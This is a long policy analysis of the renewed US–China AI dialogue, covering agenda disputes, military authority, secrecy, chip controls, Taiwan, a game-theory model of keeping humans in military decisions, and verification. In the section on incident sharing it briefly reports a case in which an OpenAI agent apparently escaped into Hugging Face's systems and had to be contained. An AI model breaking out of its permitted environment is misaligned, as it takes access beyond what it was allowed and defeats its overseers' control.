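The talks are hard to sustain partly because the two governments want to discuss different things and send delegates who cannot make commitments on behalf of their armed forces. The governments also disagree about whether openness is safe, fear giving away intelligence, and depend on their presidents to keep the talks going. The 2026 arrangements eased the dispute over the agenda, mostly by leaving weapons off it, but did little about secrecy and moved the talks further from the people who run the two militaries.

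The Chinese officials who went to Geneva do not seem to have published accounts of the talks, so the Chinese side of the story comes mostly from scholars and commentators who did not take part.

### Safety or standing

When American officials propose talks on AI risk, they usually mean technical risk, such as model failures or misuse. Chinese officials also want to discuss access to technology and China's standing as an equal. Each side tends to see the other's topic as a trick. A Chinese official may think that limits on advanced AI would lock in the American lead, while an American official may think that if the talks cover chips, China will expect a concession for every step on safety.

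The two governments went to Geneva with incompatible positions. Before the meeting, a senior American official told reporters that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to TechCentral. The Chinese delegates then tried to get those policies reversed, China-US Focus reports. Hass, who handled China policy in Obama's White House, calls the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast and blames poor diplomatic preparation. Better preparation might have prevented a wasted day, but it probably would not have produced an agreed agenda, because each government already knew fairly well what the other wanted.

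The breadth of the term "AI" makes this worse. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings pointed out that in many US–China discussions it can mean anything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons. A diplomat can therefore raise chip sales in a meeting about "AI" and still be on topic.

Bessent has not helped on the question of standing. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he told CNBC he did not think there would be talks if China were leading the race. He also said Washington would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could easily hear that as an invitation to adopt American rules. After Geneva, Geopolitechs wrote that some Chinese experts believed China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to meet legal requirements on watermarking and safety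 evaluation while American companies mostly made voluntary promises.

Americans also worry about traps. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The Times describes a fear that China will plead weakness to win concessions, as some in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Meanwhile, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities, which is close to what Chinese officials suspect the talks are for.

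The near-identical texts of September 2026 show that a shared agenda is possible. Chinese interest in extreme risks has grown since Geneva. Singer cites tests by the Shanghai AI Lab, whose results an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the new dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. That should ease both sides' fear of a trap.

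It is less clear whether this progress extends to weapons. CNAS calls military AI the "most tractable issue" because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas talks on misuse soon raise the issue of China's surveillance of dissidents. The Times calls regulating AI in the two militaries "an almost unfathomable goal". Both presidents accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which supports CNAS's view, but the September texts leave weapons out, which supports that of The Times. Both views may be right if the governments can agree on a principle about weapons but not on anything that affects how their forces operate.

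Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, criticizes Beijing for calling for substantive talks without publicly setting out an agenda or objectives, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. Beijing has done this even though it wants equal standing.

### Who can speak for the armed forces

Suppose Bessent proposed that each navy report the loss of an armed drone boat within an hour. He Lifeng, as a trade negotiator, could not accept this himself. He would have to pass the proposal to the Central Military Commission, whose officers would consult the navy, and the navy might question why the request came from a trade negotiator. Bessent would likewise need Hegseth's agreement. By the time both had an answer, the next meeting might be about a trade issue such as soybeans.

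Neither government listed a defence ministry among its participants in the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. It infers that China saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with the United States.

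American officials rarely meet a Chinese officer with the authority to make an agreement. Sullivan met one in August 2024, when he held talks in Beijing with General Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 China announced that Zhang was under investigation.

But negotiators do not always need formal authority. Sullivan and Wang Yi did not command any missiles, but they were able to negotiate the Lima sentence because each could take a draft to his president. Bessent and He Lifeng have the same access. He Lifeng has known Xi since they worked together in Fujian province in the 1980s, and Bessent's incident channel went from an American proposal to a presidential agreement in less than a week. The Geneva diplomats had far less access. Putting finance and trade officials in charge has therefore probably made it easier to reach agreement on AI in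 general.

The choice of Bessent has probably made things worse for military AI. After two presidents approve a sentence, someone has to work out what a radar operator or a drone crew should do differently, and nobody on the economic side has that job. The choice also fits Trump's priorities. In an interview in *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in the Biden administration, says that Trump has long seen the rivalry as primarily economic and cares less about the security concerns that worry many others in Washington.

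In the summer there was a rumour that China would send someone more senior. MacCarthy and Schonander mention Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The analyst Paul Triolo wrote that such seniority would help only if both sides also brought experts in AI, cyber operations and intelligence.

Another obstacle is what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises. ChinaTalk describes both governments as being in the early stages of forming positions and recruiting experts. Singer suggests that American officials work closely with AI developers while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

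Engineers from AI companies would help with testing models but much less with weapons. They may know why a model misreads an image, but not whether a tired crew would believe the misreading. The officers who do know are the least free to discuss it with a foreign government, and neither side is publicly known to have brought any such officers to New York.

### Why the PLA may prefer secrecy

American officials usually treat openness as good in itself. Lonergan reports that Bessent described the purpose of the incident channel as "moving from opaque to more transparency". Chinese officers have long argued that openness favours the stronger side, and their argument deserves serious attention.

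The argument for secrecy comes from nuclear weapons. Suppose an attacker has found 95 of a country's missile launchers and can destroy all of them. If the attacker knows that the country has 100, it can expect five to survive, and may hope that missile defences will stop whatever they fire. If the country could have anything from 100 to 200, the attacker has to fear up to 105 survivors. Keeping the total secret therefore protects the country. A country with thousands of warheads can publish its total without losing much protection, because enough would survive anyway.

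AI strengthens the argument for secrecy. Software that searches satellite images makes hidden launchers easier to find, so any remaining secrecy is more valuable. Military software also has weak points that an enemy can exploit once it knows about them. This may matter more to a weaker force, which may depend heavily on one system and have fewer other ways to fight if it fails.

Chinese officials add that intentions matter more than numbers. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has refused to make the same promise. American requests for more openness can therefore look to Beijing like attempts to identify targets by a country that reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first.

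Americans reply that if their planners think China might have 200 launchers, they will prepare for 200, and China may face a larger force than if it had admitted to having 100. They also doubt that China is still weak enough to need secrecy, since the Pentagon estimates that its stockpile has grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. They add that a promise about intentions is hard to check and easy to break.

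Neither side is entirely right about secrecy, but the case for it is much weaker for rules than for forces. When the Pentagon published its directive on autonomous weapons, it did not reveal where any ship was or how to fool a sensor. China could publish who must approve an autonomous weapon, and what tests it must pass, with similarly little risk. CNAS thinks having such a policy helps the United States in practice, because American diplomats can speak about it clearly and with authority.

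The PLA accepts openness when it reveals little. China agreed in 2009 to notify Russia of ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 it gave the United States some warning before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. In both cases, the notice revealed little beyond the launch itself, which others would have detected anyway, and it made a false alarm less likely.

China may not remain the side that prefers secrecy about AI. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, leading Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are weak evidence about weapons, but Americans may become more secretive themselves if they feel that their lead is disappearing. Trump's June memorandum already has a classified annex. The September agreements do not address this secrecy,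 because an alert after an accident would not tell either side what rules the other's forces normally follow.

### What a failure gives away

Even governments that liked openness in principle would hesitate to explain a particular accident. The more useful an explanation is to the other side, the more it tends to reveal. Take an invented case in which an armed drone boat fires on a fishing vessel:

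| What the owner tells the other side | How it helps | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The boat is ours, and we have lost contact with it | The other navy can keep clear and need not assume an attack | That the radio link failed |
| Its software mistook the vessel for a warship | The shot looks like an error | What kind of mistake the software makes |
| It makes this mistake when the sun is low | Other ships can avoid the next one | How to hide from the boat or fool it |
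| Here are the recordings and test results | Experts can check whether the story is true | Much of how the system works |

In a crisis, a first message denying that the government ordered the attack would provide most of the benefit and require very little of the sender. It is also the easiest message to fake, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same words. The other side would want the recordings before believing it.

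Former American officials openly say that the talks have intelligence value. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Without it, she asked, how could the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it?" Chu was arguing for the talks, but a Chinese security official could cite her remark as a reason to say nothing in them.

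The American side has the same concern. Gewirtz says that when he and his colleagues prepared Biden, Sullivan and others for meetings with Chinese officials, they always kept in mind that the Chinese were gathering information. He describes an atmosphere of "very low to almost no trust".

This affects civilian AI as well. In *MAD problem*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that data used to monitor a model's safety is hard to separate from information that helps to develop one. Singer supports sharing methods for testing models, but not explaining how testers get a model to disclose sensitive data. China Daily reports that James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, says arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. Secrecy is a major reason they lack this data for military AI.

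Even so, governments have shared safety information with rivals before. During the Cold War, Americans told the Soviet Union about electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without a code. They could describe the idea without revealing the codes, and the United States was safer if Soviet warheads had locks too. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, a Pentagon advisory board published a summary of the failures. Patriot is still in service, so the Pentagon evidently thought it could disclose some of them without making the weapon useless.

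Kyle Chan's proposal of "selective sharing" follows the same logic. He would begin with limited information about incidents, including public material, and add more over time. Xiao gives a possible example. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and engineers contained it with help from an open Chinese model. Officials could study that case together without either military revealing anything. This would be good practice, but it would not tell them how the PLA or the US Navy would explain firing at a ship.

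The incident channel eases this obstacle only slightly. It gives officials somewhere to send the first message in the table, but the governments have not agreed what a message must contain. An official would therefore have to decide during an emergency how much to reveal, probably with intelligence officers urging silence, and waiting might be the safest choice for that official's career.

### A calendar made of summits

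Presidents can start talks that their officials would not have started, but they seldom have time to keep them going. In April 2024, five months after the leaders promised a working group on AI at Woodside, CNAS (2024) found little progress in defining it. Officials held no follow-up talks after the leaders met in Busan in 2025.

Summits do create deadlines. Hass argues that by announcing the AI dialogue in May 2026, when they already expected to meet again in September, Trump and Xi committed themselves to showing some progress before then. They did show some, but officials held their first AI meeting only five days before the presidents met. The subject needs months of dull technical work, but officials give it a few hurried days before each summit and then leave it until the next one.

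The talks also depend on what Trump and Xi want. Gewirtz thinks both understand that their meetings hold the relationship together, and that without them things could "go off the rails very easily". He also thinks Trump chose this approach to China himself, against the instincts of many of his advisers. If so, few people around Trump would push to continue the AI dialogue if he lost interest. Xi's support is probably steadier, and Sullivan told The Times that China's sense of urgency has grown since 2024.

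Turnover among officials also makes the talks hard to sustain. The American staff who ran the Geneva talks left when Biden did, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. China's officials usually stay longer, but He Lifeng will be 72 when the Communist Party holds its next congress in autumn 2027, well past the customary retirement age of 68. New negotiators may first have to establish what their predecessors meant by terms such as "incident".

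The AI dialogue has no known standing body to keep it going between summits. A small permanent staff would keep the records, follow up on unanswered questions and set the next date. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with questions about their missile treaties. Each side appointed a commissioner, and the two teams met at least twice a year, whether or not the leaders had a summit planned.

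Godek and Elmgren find that US–China channels can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some value in them. The MMCA's yearly meetings have continued under several presidents on each side, which is the best evidence that talks don't depend entirely on the leaders. But China suspended even those meetings in 2022, so a regular calendar does little to prevent a suspension, though it makes talks easier to resume.

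Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She notes that the New York meeting went ahead even though Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies not long before. Governments can evidently ignore bad timing when their leaders want a summit. A meeting of engineers or naval officers is much easier to cancel, and the cancellation may not make the news.

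In the short term, the 2026 arrangements have made this dependence less of a problem, because the presidents have met often and the trade consultations give Bessent and He other reasons to see each other. In the long term, they may have made it worse by tying the AI talks to a personal relationship and a tariff truce. In October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that one meaningful result of the next round would be to turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue". The September texts promised only one further exchange, due by November.

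## Can two rivals gain from talking while they compete?

Two rivals can gain from talking if each would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Talk alone does much less if either could gain by breaking its word. One dialogue could therefore help with nuclear launch, which is close to the first situation, but fail with drone swarms, which are closer to the second. Disputes over chips, tariffs and Taiwan also affect what each government is willing to say about AI.

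### Export controls and the trade truce

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict a common way around its chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best Nvidia chips can rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its AI models there. Data centres anywhere will now need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from these chips to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, because Washington fears the chips could reach China from there.

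The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department, which leads the AI talks, therefore helped write a restriction that China condemned the next day. A Chinese spokesman said such coercion ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). China threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the summit.

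MacCarthy (2026) more or less predicted this in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, though Beijing denies she was a spy. MacCarthy expected the scandal to bring tighter controls without ending the AI dialogue. Controls did tighten, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but there is no public sign of the technical discussions he expected before their meeting.

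In October, China too proposed curbs on its technology exports, including AI, on national security grounds (PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026)).

American officials usually say that chip controls protect national security and are not negotiable, but the trade truce has made that position less clear. After Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in Busan, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that other controls are negotiable too.

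In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by only two months, which pushed technology restrictions into the next round of bargaining, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent and He are responsible for both that bargaining and the AI dialogue. If the truce collapses in January, the AI talks could lose the meetings they now depend on.

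### Taiwan

Taiwan is probably the issue most likely to stop the talks. China claims the island, while American law commits the United States to helping Taiwan defend itself. A $14 billion package that includes air-defence missiles would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan so far. The United States paused the sale after the May summit, and it was still stalled in late September (Wu, 2026, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*).

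Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", according to *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation. He also acknowledged discussing the package with Xi, which FDD's *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) calls an abrupt departure from longstanding policy. In September, Beijing reportedly warned that it would cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved the sale (*Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). Analysts then expected more delay because the presidents planned to meet twice more that year (*U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

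The AI talks depend on those summits, so they benefit when Washington delays approving the arms package, though Taiwan is left waiting for its missiles. Washington may have less reason to wait after the Miami summit. If Trump then approves the package, China could suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended the nuclear talks in 2024.

### The belief that the leader will win

Both governments say they want to manage the risks of AI, but neither wants to slow down. In September, several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI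 "exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too.

The United States is open about its belief in leading, and Trump said after the summit that he still intended to outpace China. China's view is harder to establish, because it may be refusing to slow down as much for economic growth as for military power. But its push to make its own chips suggests that it does not want its security to depend on American goodwill.

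A country that takes an extra year to test a weapon loses little if AI spreads through armies gradually, as radios did. But that year could decide the contest if the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting military advantage. Nobody knows which is true, but a government that fears the second will see caution as risky.

### Chips for safety

Some analysts think Washington should use the controls as a bargaining tool. In a "chips for safety" deal, as Singer defines it, the United States would let China buy more advanced AI chips, and China would in return promise to do more to make its AI safe. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials sought relief from the controls, but neither government seems to have publicly proposed this exchange since the talks resumed.

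According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls U.S. chip export controls "an act of aggression." He argues that Washington should be willing to compromise on them because they did not stop China from creating powerful AI.

The best argument for a deal is that it would offer China something valuable for a commitment it might not otherwise make. The controls may also lose value over time. MacCarthy argues that they push China towards making its own chips. If he is right, Washington should trade them while they are still worth something. But he and Schonander reject any exchange of chips for restraint and want the two subjects kept apart.

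The main problem is that China could break its promises and keep the chips. Suppose the United States sold China 100,000 advanced chips in return for a promise that a PLA officer would approve every strike. If Washington later discovered that the PLA had broken the promise, it could stop the next shipment but could not recover the first. By then, the PLA might have used some of those chips to train its targeting software.

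The exchange would work somewhat better for civilian AI, because outsiders can download and test many Chinese models. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which one such model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. Washington could check whether later versions improved, but it has no comparable way to test PLA software. Even in civilian AI, rewarding China for safety measures could encourage it to withhold ones it would have taken anyway.

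It is also unclear how much China would concede to get American chips. In January 2026 the United States began considering some chip sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). According to FDD, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but China's commerce ministry reportedly held them up over security concerns. Trump explained in May that the Chinese "want to develop their own", according to an account from Fudan University. The sales were still stalled in September (Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026)).

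MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) infers that winning relief from the controls has become less urgent for Beijing. Beijing's anger over the November rule shows that it still cares about relief, probably most for the advanced chips that Washington is least willing to sell. Trump might not be able to deliver those anyway, because the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and MacCarthy reports that House leaders of both parties support tighter controls.

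Others argue that safety requires tighter controls. Anthropic warns that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out their products and governments will be afraid to regulate. This is plausible, but Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and so has a commercial interest in the controls. A country that is far behind may also rush to catch up. Industry analyst Paul Triolo objects that publicly trying to hold China back will make technical talks on safety harder, Domino Theory reports.

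MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, as saying that even harsher controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". China attended the Shenzhen summit three days after the new rule, which gives his claim some support. However, attending a summit is much easier than speaking openly about an accident, and there is no evidence yet of how the controls affect such openness.

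### A two-player example

Whether talk can work without such a trade depends largely on what each side would gain by cheating. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to keep a human in some military decision or to automate it. Neither can see the other's choice. The table shows what one country receives, with higher numbers better, and the other country faces the same numbers:

| | The other keeps a human | The other automates |
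|---|---|---|
| Keep a human | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

The best result is for both the United States and China to keep a human in the loop, because accidents are then less likely and neither has an advantage in speed. The worst result for either country is to be the only one that does so, because its rival can then act faster.

Let *p* be the chance that the other country keeps a human. The average results are:

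Keep a human: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Automate: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Keeping a human is at least as good as automating when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 50%. A government that puts *p* at 40% will automate, because 1.4 is more than 1.2. If talks raise its estimate to 60%, it will keep a human, because 1.8 is more than 1.6. Reassurance helps because each country was ready to automate out of fear, not to gain an advantage over the other.

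Now raise the gain from automating alone from 2 to 4, perhaps because it would win a battle. Automating is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than keeping a human:

| Chance that the other keeps a human | Keep a human | Automate, if doing so alone is worth 2 | Automate, if doing so alone is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
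| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Reassurance no longer helps, because a government does better by automating even if it is certain the other will keep a human in the loop. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments automate and receive 1, although each would have received 3 if both had kept a human in the loop.

Checks could change the result even if they were far from perfect. Suppose the other country has a chance *q* of discovering the cheating early enough to automate too, which would leave the cheater with 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from not cheating once *q* exceeds 1/3. But the other country has to discover the cheating before the cheater gains its advantage, and a battle might not leave time for that.

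A promise to keep a human is also hard to trust in the first version, because a country would make it whatever its plans were. Even a country that secretly plans to automate wants the other to keep a human, because it then receives 2 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A promise is more convincing if it comes with something hard to fake, such as years of training officers to review a machine's targets.

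### Nuclear launch, targeting and drone swarms

Nuclear launch fits the first version best, and may be an even easier case. MacCarthy and Schonander believe each country would keep humans in charge whatever the other did. If so, the value of being the only country to keep a human rises from 0 to perhaps 2, and keeping a human is always the better choice. This makes sense for a country with missiles hidden on submarines. It can retaliate hours after an attack, so automation would save it little time and could start a war by mistake.

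A country that feared losing both its leaders and its missiles in a first strike, as China might, would have more reason to automate. Talks might help by persuading Chinese leaders that such a strike is unlikely, but those leaders would probably also want to see changes in American forces.

A small survey gives some support for treating nuclear weapons as one of the easier topics. For ChinaTalk, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six were involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel found the participants mostly through professional contacts, so the result is only suggestive.

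Targeting could fit either version, depending on whether fighting has begun. In peacetime, an officer who takes two minutes to check whether a ship is hostile loses very little and may prevent a disaster. In a battle, the same delay could get the officer's own ship sunk. Two navies could therefore move from the first version to the second within hours. Reassurance about targeting is likely to be most useful before fighting starts, when an accident could begin a war that neither side wants.

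Drone swarms mostly fit the second version. An enemy will jam radio links, and a swarm that needs permission for every attack may be useless when the links fail. A commander could gain a lot by letting the drones choose their own targets, and the other side might not know until the drones attacked. A general promise to keep humans in control of swarms would therefore be weak without a way to verify it. A narrower promise, such as keeping armed swarms a certain distance from the other side's crewed ships in peacetime, might still work because a breach would be easier to see and would bring little advantage.

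These numbers are invented, and a government is not really a single player. A president who fears an accidental war may value automation at 2, while a navy that fears losing a war may value it at 4. The belief that the leader in AI will win raises the number for both.

### The American sceptics' case

American sceptics argue that talks produce little more than words. Harding doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would meaningfully constrain China. ChinaTalk cites the two governments' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. The promise was short-lived, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

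Supporters reply that the two sides should use the talks to share information, not to restrain each other. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to describe its methods and then act for its own reasons, so there is no bargain to break. This answers the sceptics well on accidents and nuclear launch, where both sides already have reasons to be careful, but not on swarms, where each has a reason to cheat.

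A more worrying claim is that talks give China time. FDD thinks Xi mainly uses summits to keep relations calm while China builds up its power. Harding cites analysts who think the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a China that is no longer short of computing power. If Washington delays tough measures for the sake of dialogue and the dialogue fails, those measures may then have less effect on China.

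But time passes whether or not the two sides talk, and the United States can use it too, so the test is whether Washington has postponed anything because of the talks. It did not postpone the November chip rule. The delayed Taiwan arms package is much better evidence for the sceptics, although Washington seems to have delayed it for the summits in general rather than for the AI talks in particular.

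Sceptics also fear that American experts will expose their methods. The United States may have more to lose because its best models are still ahead of China's. Singer would limit what each side shares, leaving out specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Such limits would reduce the danger but not remove it, since even a question can reveal what an expert is worried about. Other supporters, including the former officials in Chow's report, add that Americans also learn from the Chinese.

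Finally, sceptics say that China treats the talks as a favour to Washington and expects concessions in return. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) describes the clearest precedent, and Beijing's reported threat to cancel the September summit suggests that it still uses this tactic.

The supporters' best reply is that Washington can refuse to make concessions to keep the talks going. If it keeps chips and Taiwan out of the AI talks, and is prepared to see the talks stop, China gains little by threatening to leave. The November summit suggests that this can work for chips, but it may not work for Taiwan. RSIS warned after the Geneva talks that nobody can completely separate a dialogue on AI from the wider relationship. An American government that needs a successful summit will also find it hard to refuse concessions.

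The last of these objections is probably the strongest, because the problem it describes has already happened. But it is a better reason to concede little in return for talks than to refuse them, since the United States would learn little about Chinese accidents by staying away.

### The Chinese sceptics' case

Chinese sceptics suspect that American talk of safety is a way to contain China. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and Lee notes that they called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion has some basis, since some Americans do want agreements that would constrain Chinese AI.

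Supporters can reply that the dangers are real for China whatever Americans intend. MacCarthy writes that a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body affiliated with China's internet regulator, recently published a report that assesses the risks of advanced AI in terms similar to the West's. The dialogue also doesn't require either country to slow down, and Trump has opposed a slowdown as firmly as Beijing has.

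They also complain that Washington's actions contradict its words. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, the United States wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's advanced AI as a strategic threat and expanding its sanctions and export controls. The commentary also identifies contradictions on the Chinese side and warns that retaliation by both countries could undermine the dialogue. The November rule makes the complaint more persuasive. But refusing to discuss accidents would not get the controls lifted, and China would lose a chance to explain itself when one of its own drones went astray.

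The hardest Chinese objection to answer is that the weaker side should not negotiate limits until it has caught up. Kimmel thinks China is following this logic with nuclear weapons, racing for parity instead of accepting controls while it is behind. An agreement that froze each side's military AI today might well preserve an American advantage.

China could, however, notify the United States that a drone has gone astray and still build as many drones as it liked. China may even gain more from such notices than the United States would, because as the smaller nuclear power it has more reason to fear that a strange event is the start of an attack. Some PLA officers may still prefer to keep American patrols uncertain and therefore cautious. This makes sense only if they expect uncertainty to deter the Americans more often than it causes a collision or a mistaken shot.

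Chinese opinion is not uniformly sceptical. After the May summit, AI Safety in China found Chinese experts cautiously optimistic about the new dialogue.

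## What further measures could be agreed, and could they be checked?

The most promising measures are rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft operate near the other side's forces, because each military could see if the other broke them. Pledges about nuclear warning systems or cyberattacks on nuclear command would address worse dangers, but neither government could check whether the other was keeping them. Other proposals, such as joint exercises, need little checking because they don't restrict what either military can do.

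### Why military AI is hard to verify

Inspectors can most easily verify limits on things they can count or measure. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone chooses its own targets.

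Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself, because its software can be changed after an inspection. The US Navy, for example, could show a Chinese inspector a control program that prevents a drone from attacking without an operator, then load a different version that evening. Altmann also expects armed forces to refuse such inspections as too intrusive. A promise to delete the software would be no easier to check, since a copy fits on a memory card.

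The hardware reveals little because the same drone can fly under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next. Researchers have more hope of checking very large civilian AI systems, which need huge data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors that record the power use of chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical inspections could often substitute for tools that do not exist yet. But software that recognises ships needs far less computing power and can run on a chip inside the drone, so even a full account of China's large data centres could reveal little about the PLA's drones.

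It is even harder for outsiders to tell what part a person played in a decision to attack, because a drone's wreckage looks the same whether or not a person chose the target. A United Nations report in 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Lawfare, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way.

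Even when everyone agrees that people were involved in a strike, outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people by Iran's count. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that blamed old data in Maven, which still listed the school as a military site. Damage at the site cannot show whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it in a second.

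Governments rarely accept strict checks on weapons of any kind. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Countries made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### What each side could still observe

Navies can see a good deal of what a drone does, even if they cannot see why. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) sorts the features of uncrewed craft by how easily another country could check them. Some examples:

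| Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and course | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Lights, markings and radio broadcasts | How the craft will respond to an attack |
| Weapons, if they are visible | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| Behaviour in routine encounters | How many craft are in an area |

Altmann proposes a way to check human control after an attack, using records that the owner cannot secretly alter:

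1. A recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and the commands. Another recorder, on the weapon, stores the moment it fired.
2. Software turns each recording into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
3. The control station sends its code to the weapon, which stores it with the time. This shows that the two were in contact.
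4. An international organisation regularly collects the codes but not the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer have military value, the organisation asks for some of them and checks that they still produce the same codes.

The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or suspicious ones, such as an attack by a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

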